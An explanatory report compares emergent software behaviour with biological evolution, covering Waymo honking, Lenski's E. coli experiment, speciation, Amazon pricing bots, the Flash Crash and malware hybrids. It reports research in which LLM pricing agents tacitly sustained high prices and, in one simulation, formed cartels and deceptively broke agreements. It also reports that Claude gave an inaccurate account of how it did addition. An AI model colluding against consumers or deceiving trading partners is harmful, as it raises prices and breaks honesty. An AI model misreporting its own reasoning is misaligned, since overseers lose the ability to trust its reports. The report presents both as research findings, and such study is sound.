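# Software behaviour that its developers did not program, and how it compares with biological evolution

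## What it means for software to do something nobody programmed

Software sometimes behaves in ways that its developers neither programmed nor expected. Computer scientists call such behaviour emergent when it belongs to a whole system and is hard to predict from the parts that people wrote. Examples include pricing programs that react to one another and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which pick up abilities and habits in training. Some of this behaviour looks inventive, and people often compare it with biological evolution, which produced eyes, wings and millions of species without a designer. How well the comparison holds depends on how each behaviour arose.

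A minor example occurred in San Francisco in the summer of 2024, when Waymo's driverless taxis were waiting between trips in a rented parking lot beside an apartment building. Randol White, who lived there, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) how the empty cars honked at each other at all hours for two weeks. Waymo attributed the honking, in CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*, to a new feature meant to prevent low-speed collisions, which made a car honk if another car came too close while reversing towards it. The feature worked well on the street, but in a lot with more than two dozen cars manoeuvring beside one another it went off constantly, peaking at around 4 a.m. The company said it "didn't quite anticipate" this, and changed the software.

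The code for the honking rule did what its programmer intended. A bug is a place where the code differs from what its author meant. There would have been one if the programmer had wanted the horn to sound at ten feet but had typed the ten into a setting measured in metres. The cars would then have honked at vehicles more than thirty feet away, and correcting that line would have fixed the problem. In the real case, the trouble arose because the cars followed a correct rule in a place that nobody had in mind, full of other cars following the same rule. A programmer could have read every line without finding a mistake.

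Behaviour can also come from training, in which case nobody wrote the rule behind it. The developers supply data for the system to imitate, or a reward signal (a score for good output, which training is meant to raise), and the behaviour is whatever training produces.

### How a trained network differs from written code

A neural network passes data through a very large number of connections, each with a number for its strength. People write the code that runs and trains the network, but they do not choose the strengths, which start out random. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program measures the error, calculates whether a slightly higher or lower strength for each connection would have reduced it, and moves each number a little in that direction. This method is called gradient descent.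 Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) puts the number of these small adjustments in the trillions.

A trained language model is a list of numbers, with no comments explaining what they do. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's model, Claude, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, although nobody gave it a method for addition. One path in the computation estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude instead described the standard schoolbook method of carrying the one. The developers therefore could not learn the method by asking the model and had to trace the computation. This took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words, and captured only a fraction of the computation.

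Researchers can also easily misread what they find in a trained network. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, told Quanta Magazine about image-recognition networks in which single neurons respond strongly to one kind of picture, such as cats. The network performs better if researchers intervene in training to stop such neurons from forming, even though it would seem to need them to recognise cats. A structure in a trained network may be left over from an early stage of training and may no longer serve any purpose, and there is no author to ask why it is there, as there usually is with ordinary code.

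### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The idea that a computer cannot surprise the people who instruct it is older than computers. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She warned against exaggerating its powers, writing that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers turned this into the stronger claim that a machine can *only* do what we order. Alan Turing (1950) pointed out in a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only". Lovelace had also noted that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. People can therefore know what they ordered a machine to do without knowing what the result will be.

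Turing addressed the objection in the form that a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he answered, and he blamed his own hurried and slipshod calculations. This reply is weak on its own, since he would have been surprised less often if he had calculated more carefully. He also expected a critic to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine, and he replied that the same is true of surprises from a person or a book. His better argument is that the objection wrongly assumes that people who know a fact immediately know all its consequences, when working them out takes real labour.

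Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that more work cannot always remove the surprise. A clear illustration uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a small table of rules. With five states and two symbols, the table has only ten entries. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that the longest a machine of this size can run before halting, when started on a blank tape, is 47,176,870 steps. The proof determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Simply running them all would not have been enough, because a machine that is still going might halt later, and only a proof can show that it never will.

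Finding the longest run for any given number of states is uncomputable, meaning that no program can produce the right value for every number. There is also no single procedure that can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Many individual programs are still easy to predict, and commercial software is mostly built to be predictable. But reading a program, even a tiny one with no errors, is not guaranteed to reveal what it will do.

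### Weak and strong emergence

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* describes several meanings of the term in science and philosophy. The most useful one for software comes from the philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997). It applies to a system of small parts with a rule that governs how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale feature of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions (how the system starts, and whatever enters it from outside), but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. The position of a clock's hands a million minutes from now is not weakly emergent, because one can work it out with a little division.

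Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway and played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Some patterns are easy to predict. A square block of four living cells, for example, never changes. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino is harder to predict. It grows irregularly, throws off smaller patterns that glide away across the grid, and settles down after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find that out was to run the game. Life patterns can also be used to build a general-purpose computer, so the limit on predicting programs applies to Life too, and no procedure can tell for every starting pattern whether it will settle.

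Strong emergence is a much bolder idea, in which a property of the whole acts on the parts with a causal power that the workings of the parts do not supply. Bedau called this "uncomfortably like magic" and could find no thriving research that used it. Each state of a digital computer follows from the previous state, the code and the input, which leaves nothing for a strongly emergent power to cause. This report can therefore leave open whether strong emergence exists elsewhere.

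Weak emergence does not depend on anybody's ignorance, because even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps to get the result. Surprise wears off once the result is known. Someone who has heard that the R pentomino in Conway's Game of Life takes 1,103 generations to settle will not be surprised by the number again, but there is still no shortcut for working it out.

Nora Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that the need for simulation is not sufficient for emergence. Patternless static on a screen might also be impossible to derive without simulation, and few people would call it emergent. Berenstain therefore also requires the large-scale behaviour to be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list of the details can capture it. This seems right for the cases that attract attention. For example, "The cars honk at each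 other at night" is a short description of many separate events. It is less clear whether the honking meets Bedau's test. Anyone who had thought about the parking lot could have deduced that some honking would occur, though predicting how much would probably have taken a simulation.

### Natural selection, breeding and species

The R pentomino changes for 1,103 steps, but change alone is not evolution in the biologist's sense. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument for natural selection to three conditions:

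- Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect how many offspring they leave.
- Differential reproduction: some variants leave more offspring than others.

The population evolves while all three conditions hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary and proposes refinements, but the simple version is enough to classify most cases.

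The conditions do not require genes, or even living things. Lewontin stressed that any mechanism of inheritance will do, and that the variants need not compete for anything scarce. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they need still undergo selection if one divides faster. He also described test-tube experiments in which bare RNA molecules evolved when supplied with an enzyme that copies them. When a substance that hinders copying was present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original RNA grows more than a thousandfold in 41 minutes. If molecules can evolve in this way, there is no obvious reason why programs could not.

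Selection works faster than most people's intuition suggests. Imagine a population of 1,000, in which 10 individuals carry a variant that leaves 10% more offspring than the ordinary type. The ratio of variant to ordinary starts at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies it by 1.1. After *t* generations it is 1.1^*t* / 99. The variant makes up half the population when this ratio reaches 1, and

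*t* = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.

The variant spreads slowly at first, reaching only about 9% after 24 generations, but it reaches 50% by generation 48 and about 99% by generation 96. This calculation leaves out luck, which can eliminate a rare variant from a real population before it spreads. It also leaves out where the variant came from. Selection changes the proportions of variants that already exist, so new ones must come from something else, such as copying errors.

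Nobody chose the winner in the example. Breeding, or artificial selection, is the same process except that a person decides which animals reproduce, or writes a rule for deciding. Turing proposed to find a good learning machine in roughly this way, by trying one design after another. He listed the "judgment of the experimenter" as the counterpart of natural selection, although strictly speaking this makes his method a form of breeding. He expected it to be quicker than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

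Programmers who breed software usually write their preferences down once, as a fitness function, a score that determines which candidates the computer copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a survey of surprises in evolutionary programs, gives the example of scoring a walking robot by the distance it covers before falling. The resulting programs may be nothing like what the programmer hoped for, but a person still set the target, whereas in natural selection there is no target and whatever leaves more copies becomes common.

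Selection can transform a population without dividing it. Biologists most often define an animal species as a group of populations whose members can breed with one another and do not normally exchange genes with other groups. This definition works badly for organisms that reproduce by simple division, such as bacteria, so biologists distinguish those species by differences in genes or way of life. Speciation is the splitting of one population into two that no longer exchange genes, and the time it takes varies enormously. In software, the closest equivalent to exchanging genes is exchanging code. A lineage of programs is a line of descent in which each member inherits traits from the one before, and two lineages have separated when code no longer passes between them. A startling new ability does not by itself make a program a new species.

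### Five questions for any case

These definitions give five questions to put to any piece of software that has done something unexpected.

1. Does anything reproduce with inheritance? Copying a file can count, provided that the copies pass on their differences. Without inheritance there is no evolution, however strange the behaviour.
2. Where does variation come from? It may come from random copying errors, from the random numbers at the start of training, or from a programmer who makes deliberate changes.
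3. Who or what sets the standard of success? It could be a person, a score that a person wrote, or nothing beyond the fact that some variants leave more copies.
4. Do changes accumulate over generations? Picking the best of one batch is selection of a sort, but complex adaptations need many rounds, each building on the last.
5. Do lineages split? A single population can improve for a very long time and remain one population.

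None of the five depends on whether anybody was surprised. Populations can evolve without surprising observers, who can also be surprised by things that are not evolving. Waymo's cars surprised their neighbours, and apparently their makers, but the cars do not reproduce. A biologist who had done the calculation for the variant with the 10% advantage, and then watched it spread through a large population, would see evolution happen roughly when expected.

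## Bacteria that began to eat citrate, and how fast new species form

Bacteria, unlike most organisms, breed fast enough for a scientist to follow them through hundreds of generations. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment with *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, that is still running. In one of his flasks the bacteria evolved the ability to eat citrate when oxygen is present, which *E. coli* normally can't do and some other species can. Biologists have since argued about why this took fifteen years and whether the result is a new species.

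### Twelve flasks and a freezer

The experiment consists of twelve populations that were identical at the start. Each day a researcher moves 1% of each population into a flask of fresh medium containing a little glucose, and the bacteria grow until the glucose runs out. A population has to double log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 times to make up for the hundredfold dilution, so it goes through about 6.6 generations a day. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples at −80 °C. The frozen cells stay alive, so a researcher can thaw an ancestor and grow it in competition with its own descendants. Jeffrey Barrick, who now runs the experiment, reported in *Return of the coli* (2025) that the laboratory had just frozen the samples for generation 82,500.

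This is natural selection rather than breeding, because the pipette picks up 1% of the cells regardless of their traits. Lenski chose a strain that reproduces only by dividing and does not exchange genes, so all new variants come from mutation.

The bacteria in every flask changed in many of the same ways. *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (Mauger, 2025) reports that the cells became larger and evolved to start growing as soon as they reached fresh medium, whereas the ancestor took about an hour. Lenski reported in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* that a typical population became about 70% fitter than the ancestor over 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few percent. However, only one population has begun to eat citrate.

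### The citrate eaters

The medium also contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. It has about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule. *E. coli* cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to tell it from related bacteria. For about 31,000 generations, all twelve populations therefore ran out of glucose every day and could not feed on the citrate that remained.

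Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, reported that one population had produced citrate users by generation 31,500. The first ones used citrate poorly, but better users took over after generation 33,000, and the population grew several-fold, which made the flask visibly cloudier.

The delay had two plausible explanations. The ability to eat citrate might need one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time but came late by chance. Or it might depend on earlier mutations that had to accumulate first. Researchers could test these explanations using frozen samples from different generations. If only luck was involved, bacteria from generation 5,000 should be as likely to produce citrate users as bacteria from generation 30,000.

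In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) describes restarting evolution from many points in the population's history. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. If the ancestor's mutation rate to citrate use had been above about 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell, the chance of seeing no mutants in a sample that large would have been under 5%. The replays used 270 clones, each descended from a single cell, and yielded 17 citrate-using mutants, all from clones of generation 20,000 or later. Something in the population's history had made such mutants more likely, though they were still very rare. Blount and his colleagues call this dependence on the past "historical contingency".

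Four years after the first report, Blount, Barrick and colleagues reported the genetic cause in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012). *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is switched off when oxygen is present. The researchers sequenced 29 clones and found that a copying error had duplicated a piece of DNA 2,933 letters long that contained *citT*. The duplication put one copy of the gene under the control of a neighbouring gene's promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches a nearby gene on and off. That promoter works in oxygen, so the cell began making the citrate transporter when oxygen was present.

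To test this, they inserted the new arrangement into a late-generation clone that could not use citrate. The clone began to use citrate very weakly and gained a competitive advantage of 1.0%. Thirteen descendants of a citrate user had lost the ability, and all of them had also lost the duplication. Many extra copies of the rearranged segment turned the late clone into a strong citrate user, about as good as those of generation 33,000. In the original ancestor, the same extra copies gave only poor and erratic growth on citrate, so strong growth also depended on the rest of the cell's chemistry.

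Blount and colleagues divide the evolution of a new ability into three stages. In potentiation, earlier mutations make the ability reachable. In actualization, a mutation first produces it, and in refinement it becomes good enough to matter. Potentiation involves no foresight. *E. coli* excretes acetate while it grows on glucose, and *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* traced part of the potentiation to a mutation that helped the bacteria feed on this acetate. The same mutation later helped save the first weak citrate users from extinction.

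Competition also seems to have delayed the evolution of citrate use. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that the first citrate mutation would have been slightly beneficial even in the ancestor. But in the early years, other mutants arose that were much better at using glucose. Over 100 generations, a 1% advantage multiplies a variant's ratio to the ordinary type by 2.7, and a 10% advantage by nearly 14,000. A slightly better mutant therefore had little chance until large improvements became scarce.

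### Why other researchers got there in weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, suspected that the daily transfer routine caused the delay. In Lenski's flasks, the ability to eat citrate helps mainly after the glucose runs out and before the next transfer, when the researcher discards 99% of the cells. Van Hofwegen and colleagues instead gave some bacteria only citrate. They gave others citrate with a little glucose or glycerol, then left them to starve for most of a week before each transfer.

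They isolated 46 independent citrate-using mutants, the first after only 12 generations. This was slower than it sounds, because the bacteria went through only about six generations between weekly transfers and spent most of the time starving. When they used Lenski's ancestral strain and his concentration of citrate, 6 of 12 flasks produced citrate users within nine weeks. The mutants they sequenced had the same kind of genetic changes as those in Lenski's flask. They concluded that the rarity of the trait was an artefact of the experimental conditions, that no "new genetic information" had evolved, and that this was probably not the origin of a species.

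Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, proposed a reason why the schedule would matter so much. Cells lose duplicated stretches of DNA at a rate of about 1% per generation, and the duplications can also slow growth while glucose is available. An early mutant could gain a little after the glucose ran out and lose it again when glucose returned the next morning. The loss rate alone would roughly cancel the 1% advantage that Blount and colleagues had measured.

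Blount and Lenski replied in an essay that Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) quotes at length. They did not dispute the data. They pointed out that their own replays had sometimes produced citrate users within weeks, given the right starting bacteria and a citrate-only medium, and that fast evolution elsewhere did not change how slowly the trait had evolved in the original experiment. They compared the complaint about new information to calling *On the Origin of Species* uninformative because its words already appeared in other books. Sandwalk adds that Minnich is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes the view that life shows signs of intelligent design. This may explain the interest in "new information", but it does not affect the experimental results.

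Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, called the debate more a matter of semantics than of science. That seems right about the information, but the delay is a real scientific question with a fairly good answer. The schedule cannot fully explain it, because Blount tested early and late clones side by side and only the late ones yielded mutants. But 30,000 generations of preparation cannot be necessary either, since Lenski's ancestor produced citrate users in nine weeks when starved for long enough. The earlier mutations probably made the trait much more likely under Lenski's routine without being essential. The quick mutants of Lenski's strain stayed weak, however, and Van Hofwegen and colleagues did not carry them through to refinement.

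*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, a 2025 paper that restates the objection, cites much older work by the geneticist Barry Hall, who isolated citrate-using bacteria in 14 days. When Lenski's twelve populations reached 80,000 generations in 2024, Barrick reported that still only one of them ate citrate.

### Are the citrate eaters a new species?

Harvard's *Evolution in real time* (2014) reported that Lenski believed one of the lines had become a new species. In 2025, Mauger reported a more modest claim from Barrick and Lenski, that a new species could emerge one day.

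The citrate users' way of life is a decent argument for calling them a new species. Gene exchange can't be used as the test because none of these bacteria exchange genes. The citrate users live on a food that other *E. coli* cannot use when oxygen is present, and they did not completely replace the bacteria around them. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes a lineage of non-users that persisted in the same flask after the citrate users had become dominant.

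The argument against calling the citrate users a new species is that the change was rather small. Van Hofwegen and colleagues argue that the bacteria only switched on existing genes in new conditions, as do many mutants that nobody calls new species. Microbiologists use citrate to identify *E. coli* because the test is convenient, which does not make citrate use a natural boundary between species. The citrate users are also not very good at living on citrate. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, let them evolve with citrate as their only food, and many cells still died.

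It is safer to call the citrate users a lineage with a new way of life, which might be the beginning of a species. Another flask has a less famous split that is arguably more impressive, although neither lineage acquired an ability as striking as eating citrate. Lenski's *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes two distinct lineages that have coexisted there for more than 40,000 generations, about half of the experiment. One is better at using glucose, and the other is better at using the acetate that the bacteria excrete.

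### How long a new species takes

In *Tree of Life Reveals Clock-Like Speciation and Diversification*, Hedges and colleagues (2015) combined 2,274 studies into a dated family tree of 50,632 species. They estimated that a new species takes about two million years to form on average, with similar figures for animals and plants. The estimate compares when a species branched off from its nearest relatives with when its own living populations began to diverge.

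An average like this includes cases where nothing in particular is pushing populations apart. Two populations on either side of a mountain range, for example, may take a million years to become incompatible. Years are also an awkward unit for comparing organisms, because generation times differ so much. The 82,500 generations in Lenski's flasks took less than four decades, but an animal with a generation time of 25 years would need about two million years for the same number. Some well-studied cases are far quicker than the average in both years and generations.

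Lake Victoria in East Africa has about 500 species of cichlid fish, most of which live nowhere else. The lake dried out near the end of the last ice age and refilled roughly 15,000 years ago. If all 500 species had come from one by repeated splitting, the number of species would have doubled about nine times (2⁹ = 512), or once every 1,700 years. This calculation is simplified, because more than one kind of fish may have recolonised the lake. Meier and colleagues (2017), in *Ancient Hybridization Fuels Rapid Adaptive Radiation*, found that the ancestors of these fish were hybrids of two distantly related lineages. Selection could therefore act on new combinations of many old variants, whereas in Lenski's flasks each useful mutation had to arise first.

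These species are also less separate than one might expect from their number. Many can produce fertile offspring together, and they stay apart largely because females choose males with their own species' colour. Where pollution has clouded the water and made colours hard to see, some have begun to merge again.

A lineage of Galápagos finches became reproductively isolated even faster, while two biologists were watching. In 1981 Peter and Rosemary Grant noticed an unfamiliar male finch on the small island of Daphne Major. He was unusually large, sang a strange song, and mated with a local finch. In *Rapid Hybrid Speciation in Darwin's Finches*, Lamichhaney and colleagues (2018) identified him from his genome as a member of another species from an island more than 100 kilometres away. From the second generation onwards, his descendants bred only with one another. Young males learn their song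 from their fathers, so the family kept his song, and its members also had beaks of a distinctive size and shape. Lamichhaney and colleagues conclude that reproductive isolation, which typically takes hundreds of generations, can arise in three. It is debatable whether a few dozen inbred birds count as a species, and they could still die out or merge with neighbouring finch populations.

Plants can form a new species in a single step, by doubling their chromosomes. Goatsbeards are yellow or purple wildflowers that people brought from Europe to the north-western United States, where different species crossed. Each parent has twelve chromosomes, in two matching sets of six, and a hybrid gets one set from each parent. A plant has to pair up matching chromosomes to make pollen or eggs, and the hybrid is mostly sterile because its two sets match badly. Occasionally an error in cell division doubles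 its chromosomes to 24. Every chromosome then has an exact partner, so the plant is fertile.

It is also reproductively isolated from both parent species, because crosses with them produce mostly sterile offspring. Its pollen and eggs carry 12 chromosomes and those of a parent species carry 6, so the offspring have 18, in three sets that cannot pair evenly. The botanist Marion Ownbey described two new goatsbeard species of this kind in 1950, only decades after their parents had reached the region. Wood and colleagues (2009), in *The Frequency of Polyploid Speciation in Vascular Plants*, estimated that an increase in the number of chromosome sets accompanies about 15% of speciation events in flowering plants and 31% in ferns.

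The time a change takes is therefore a poor guide to the kind of process that produced it. Much the same genetic change allowed *E. coli* to use citrate after a few weeks under one laboratory routine and after fifteen years under another. A new species may take two million years to split off, or it may form through one faulty cell division. Slow change is not necessarily evolution, either. A bristlecone pine can grow and change for more than 4,000 years, but it does not evolve, because it is a single tree.

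Time does limit how much selection can build, though generations matter more than years. The doubled goatsbeards became reproductively isolated at once because the doubling only had to produce that isolation. Their leaves, flowers and seeds had already evolved over a very long time in their ancestors. An eye or a wing that requires hundreds of successive improvements cannot appear in three generations by natural selection. If something that complex does appear so quickly, most of it must have existed already, or some other process must have made it.

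## Ordinary programs that misbehaved together: pricing bots, a market crash and hybrid malware

Programs can produce bizarre results within days, without any evolution, by reacting to one another. In the best-known case, two booksellers' programs, each following a one-line rule, raised the price of a biology book to more than $23 million.

### The book about flies

In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on how fruit flies develop. The book was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, but two booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy. Eisen kept reloading the page until he worked out the pattern in the prices, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

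Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath evidently wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen's best guess was that bordeebook did not own a copy. Bordeebook had far more positive customer ratings than most sellers, so a buyer might pay it a higher price, and it could then buy profnath's copy and keep the difference. Each rule is sensible as long as the other seller's price does not change.

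With both rules running, one full round multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

Ten rounds multiply it by 1.2684¹⁰, or about 10.8. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such failures, gives bordeebook's price on the first day as $2,198,177.95. According to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April, which is time for ten daily rounds. The formula fits the prices he recorded very closely:

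| Rounds | Price from the formula | Price Eisen recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,788,233 | nearly $2.8 million |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

After ten rounds the formula is off by only $41, probably because the published ratios are rounded.

Neither rule took account of what the book cost or what anyone would pay for it, so nothing kept the prices stable. Because profnath undercut bordeebook by only 0.17%, any bordeebook markup above about 0.17% would have made both prices rise without limit, while a smaller one would have made them fall slowly towards zero. At the actual rate, a price of $135 would take about 41 days to reach $2.2 million, so the climb may have begun in late February.

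On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. Eisen thought an Amazon employee had probably stepped in, according to UPI (2011). Bordeebook's price was again about 1.2706 times profnath's, so its program was apparently still following the same rule.

Nobody wrote an instruction to raise the price by 27% a day. The spiral does not meet Bedau's strict test for weak emergence, because one multiplication gives the price on any date without running the programs. But that calculation needs both ratios, and each seller presumably knew only its own. The spiral came from the interaction of the two programs and was hard to foresee from either one alone. It also involved no reproduction, since the same two programs ran throughout and only the prices changed.

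### The Flash Crash

A much larger feedback loop may have contributed to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Staff of two US market regulators published their explanation that September. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises it, a trader used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index, at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Misunderstood Finance's *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010) reprints one of the official lessons, that high volume does not reliably show that a market has enough willing buyers and sellers.

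CME Group, which runs the exchange where the contracts trade, disputed the official account, saying that the sale made up only 1.3% of that day's volume in those contracts. In 2015 US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the next year, but economists disagree about how much his orders mattered. The book's price can be recalculated almost to the dollar from two rules, but no similar calculation exists for the crash, which involved thousands of traders. The loop that regulators described is plausible, but it is probably only part of the cause.

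### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules. Newer pricing agents use language models, and their owners can simply tell them to maximise profit. Several research groups have tested whether such agents will keep prices high together when nobody has suggested it.

The experiments use two benchmarks: the competitive price, at which no seller can gain by changing its own price alone, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of all the sellers would charge. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market of four sellers in which the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each seller earns 0.08 per round when all charge the competitive price and 0.20 when all charge the monopoly price. But if one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and each of the others earns 0.08. High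 prices are therefore hard to sustain unless each seller expects the others to retaliate against a price cut.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds. The agents saw each other's prices but could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention cooperation. Prices settled above the competitive level under both sets of instructions that the researchers tried. When the instructions only repeated that profit was the goal, the agents earned close to monopoly profits. Prices were lower when the instructions also said that a lower price usually sells more. The researchers later got similar results with GPT-5.2.

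The agents wrote a plan after each round, which let Fish and colleagues test one possible cause. They reran the simulation from an early round after replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such plans can raise prices, but they may explain only a small part of the original result, since just 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, and these cuts faded over several rounds. In economic theory, the threat of such a response can keep prices high without any agreement.

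The effect depends on which sellers are competing and how many there are. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two agents instructed to pursue long-run profit priced 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one of the two pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less market data. Three agents with the long-run instruction reached 36%, but five reached only 3%.

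Lee's results suggest that mixing models from different companies does not reliably make a market more competitive. When all four sellers ran the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. High prices alone are weak evidence of successful coordination. In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices and did the most to raise prices overall, but DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models might behave differently.

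The software around the model also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents could sustain high prices when they saw the full recent price history and set a new price every round. Agents that saw only summaries and occasionally updated their strategy moved towards the competitive price level when they faced one another. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law.

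Agents that can write to each other sometimes make explicit deals. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines in a simulation. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a drink, got the others to agree, and immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six runs, and broke 11 agreements in total. The models knew that they were in a simulation, and the researchers regarded the results as isolated observations that could not support a confident comparison of the models.

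All of these experiments used simulated markets. There is some evidence from real markets, but it concerns older kinds of pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits the idea that the interaction between the programs causes the increase.

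Pricing agents do not reproduce, whether they learn their behaviour or follow a fixed rule. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, an agent's notes passed from one round to the next, which looks a little like inheritance. But each set of notes had exactly one successor, so no variant could leave more copies than another.

### Viruses that infected worms

Malicious software can reproduce. A computer virus inserts its code into other programs, while a worm is a complete program that spreads copies of itself to other computers. A virus can therefore infect a worm by accident, and the worm then carries the virus to each computer it reaches.

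Botezatu (2012), in *Virus infects worm by mistake*, reported that the security company Bitdefender had found 40,000 such hybrids in a collection of 10 million files, or 0.4%. In one example, a worm called Rimecud carried a virus called Virtob. Botezatu thought most of these combinations were probably unintended. However, the figure counts files, so a single accidental pairing that spread well could account for many of them.

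A hybrid can pass on its combination of traits, but it is not evidence that accidents can build complex abilities, because people had already written both programs. The goatsbeards with doubled chromosomes likewise inherited nearly everything from their parent species.

*Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) describes accidents that are more like mutations. Random damage to one virus produced a version that could still spread but that most antivirus scanners missed. A fault in Microsoft Word also corrupted viruses in documents, creating thousands of variants, some of which could still copy themselves.

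The damaged virus seems to meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because it differed from other copies, passed the difference on, and presumably survived more often on computers with scanners. Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that malware gains no reproductive advantage by changing only its appearance, and that real evolution requires new functions. That seems too strict. A moth that birds find harder to see has an advantage even if it does nothing new, and their own example of the damaged virus works in much the same way.

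Their claim that malware lacks sustained adaptation is better supported. They describe no case in which one useful accident built on another until the malware had a complex new ability. They concluded in 2011 that "self-evolving malware has yet to appear", and as far as they knew, people had designed all of the more than 700,000 malicious programs that appeared in 2007. Small accidental improvements could have gone unnoticed, because an analyst who finds a slightly altered virus might wrongly assume that somebody altered it on purpose, but a long series of them would be harder to miss. This evidence cannot rule out that malware has adapted by itself since 2011.

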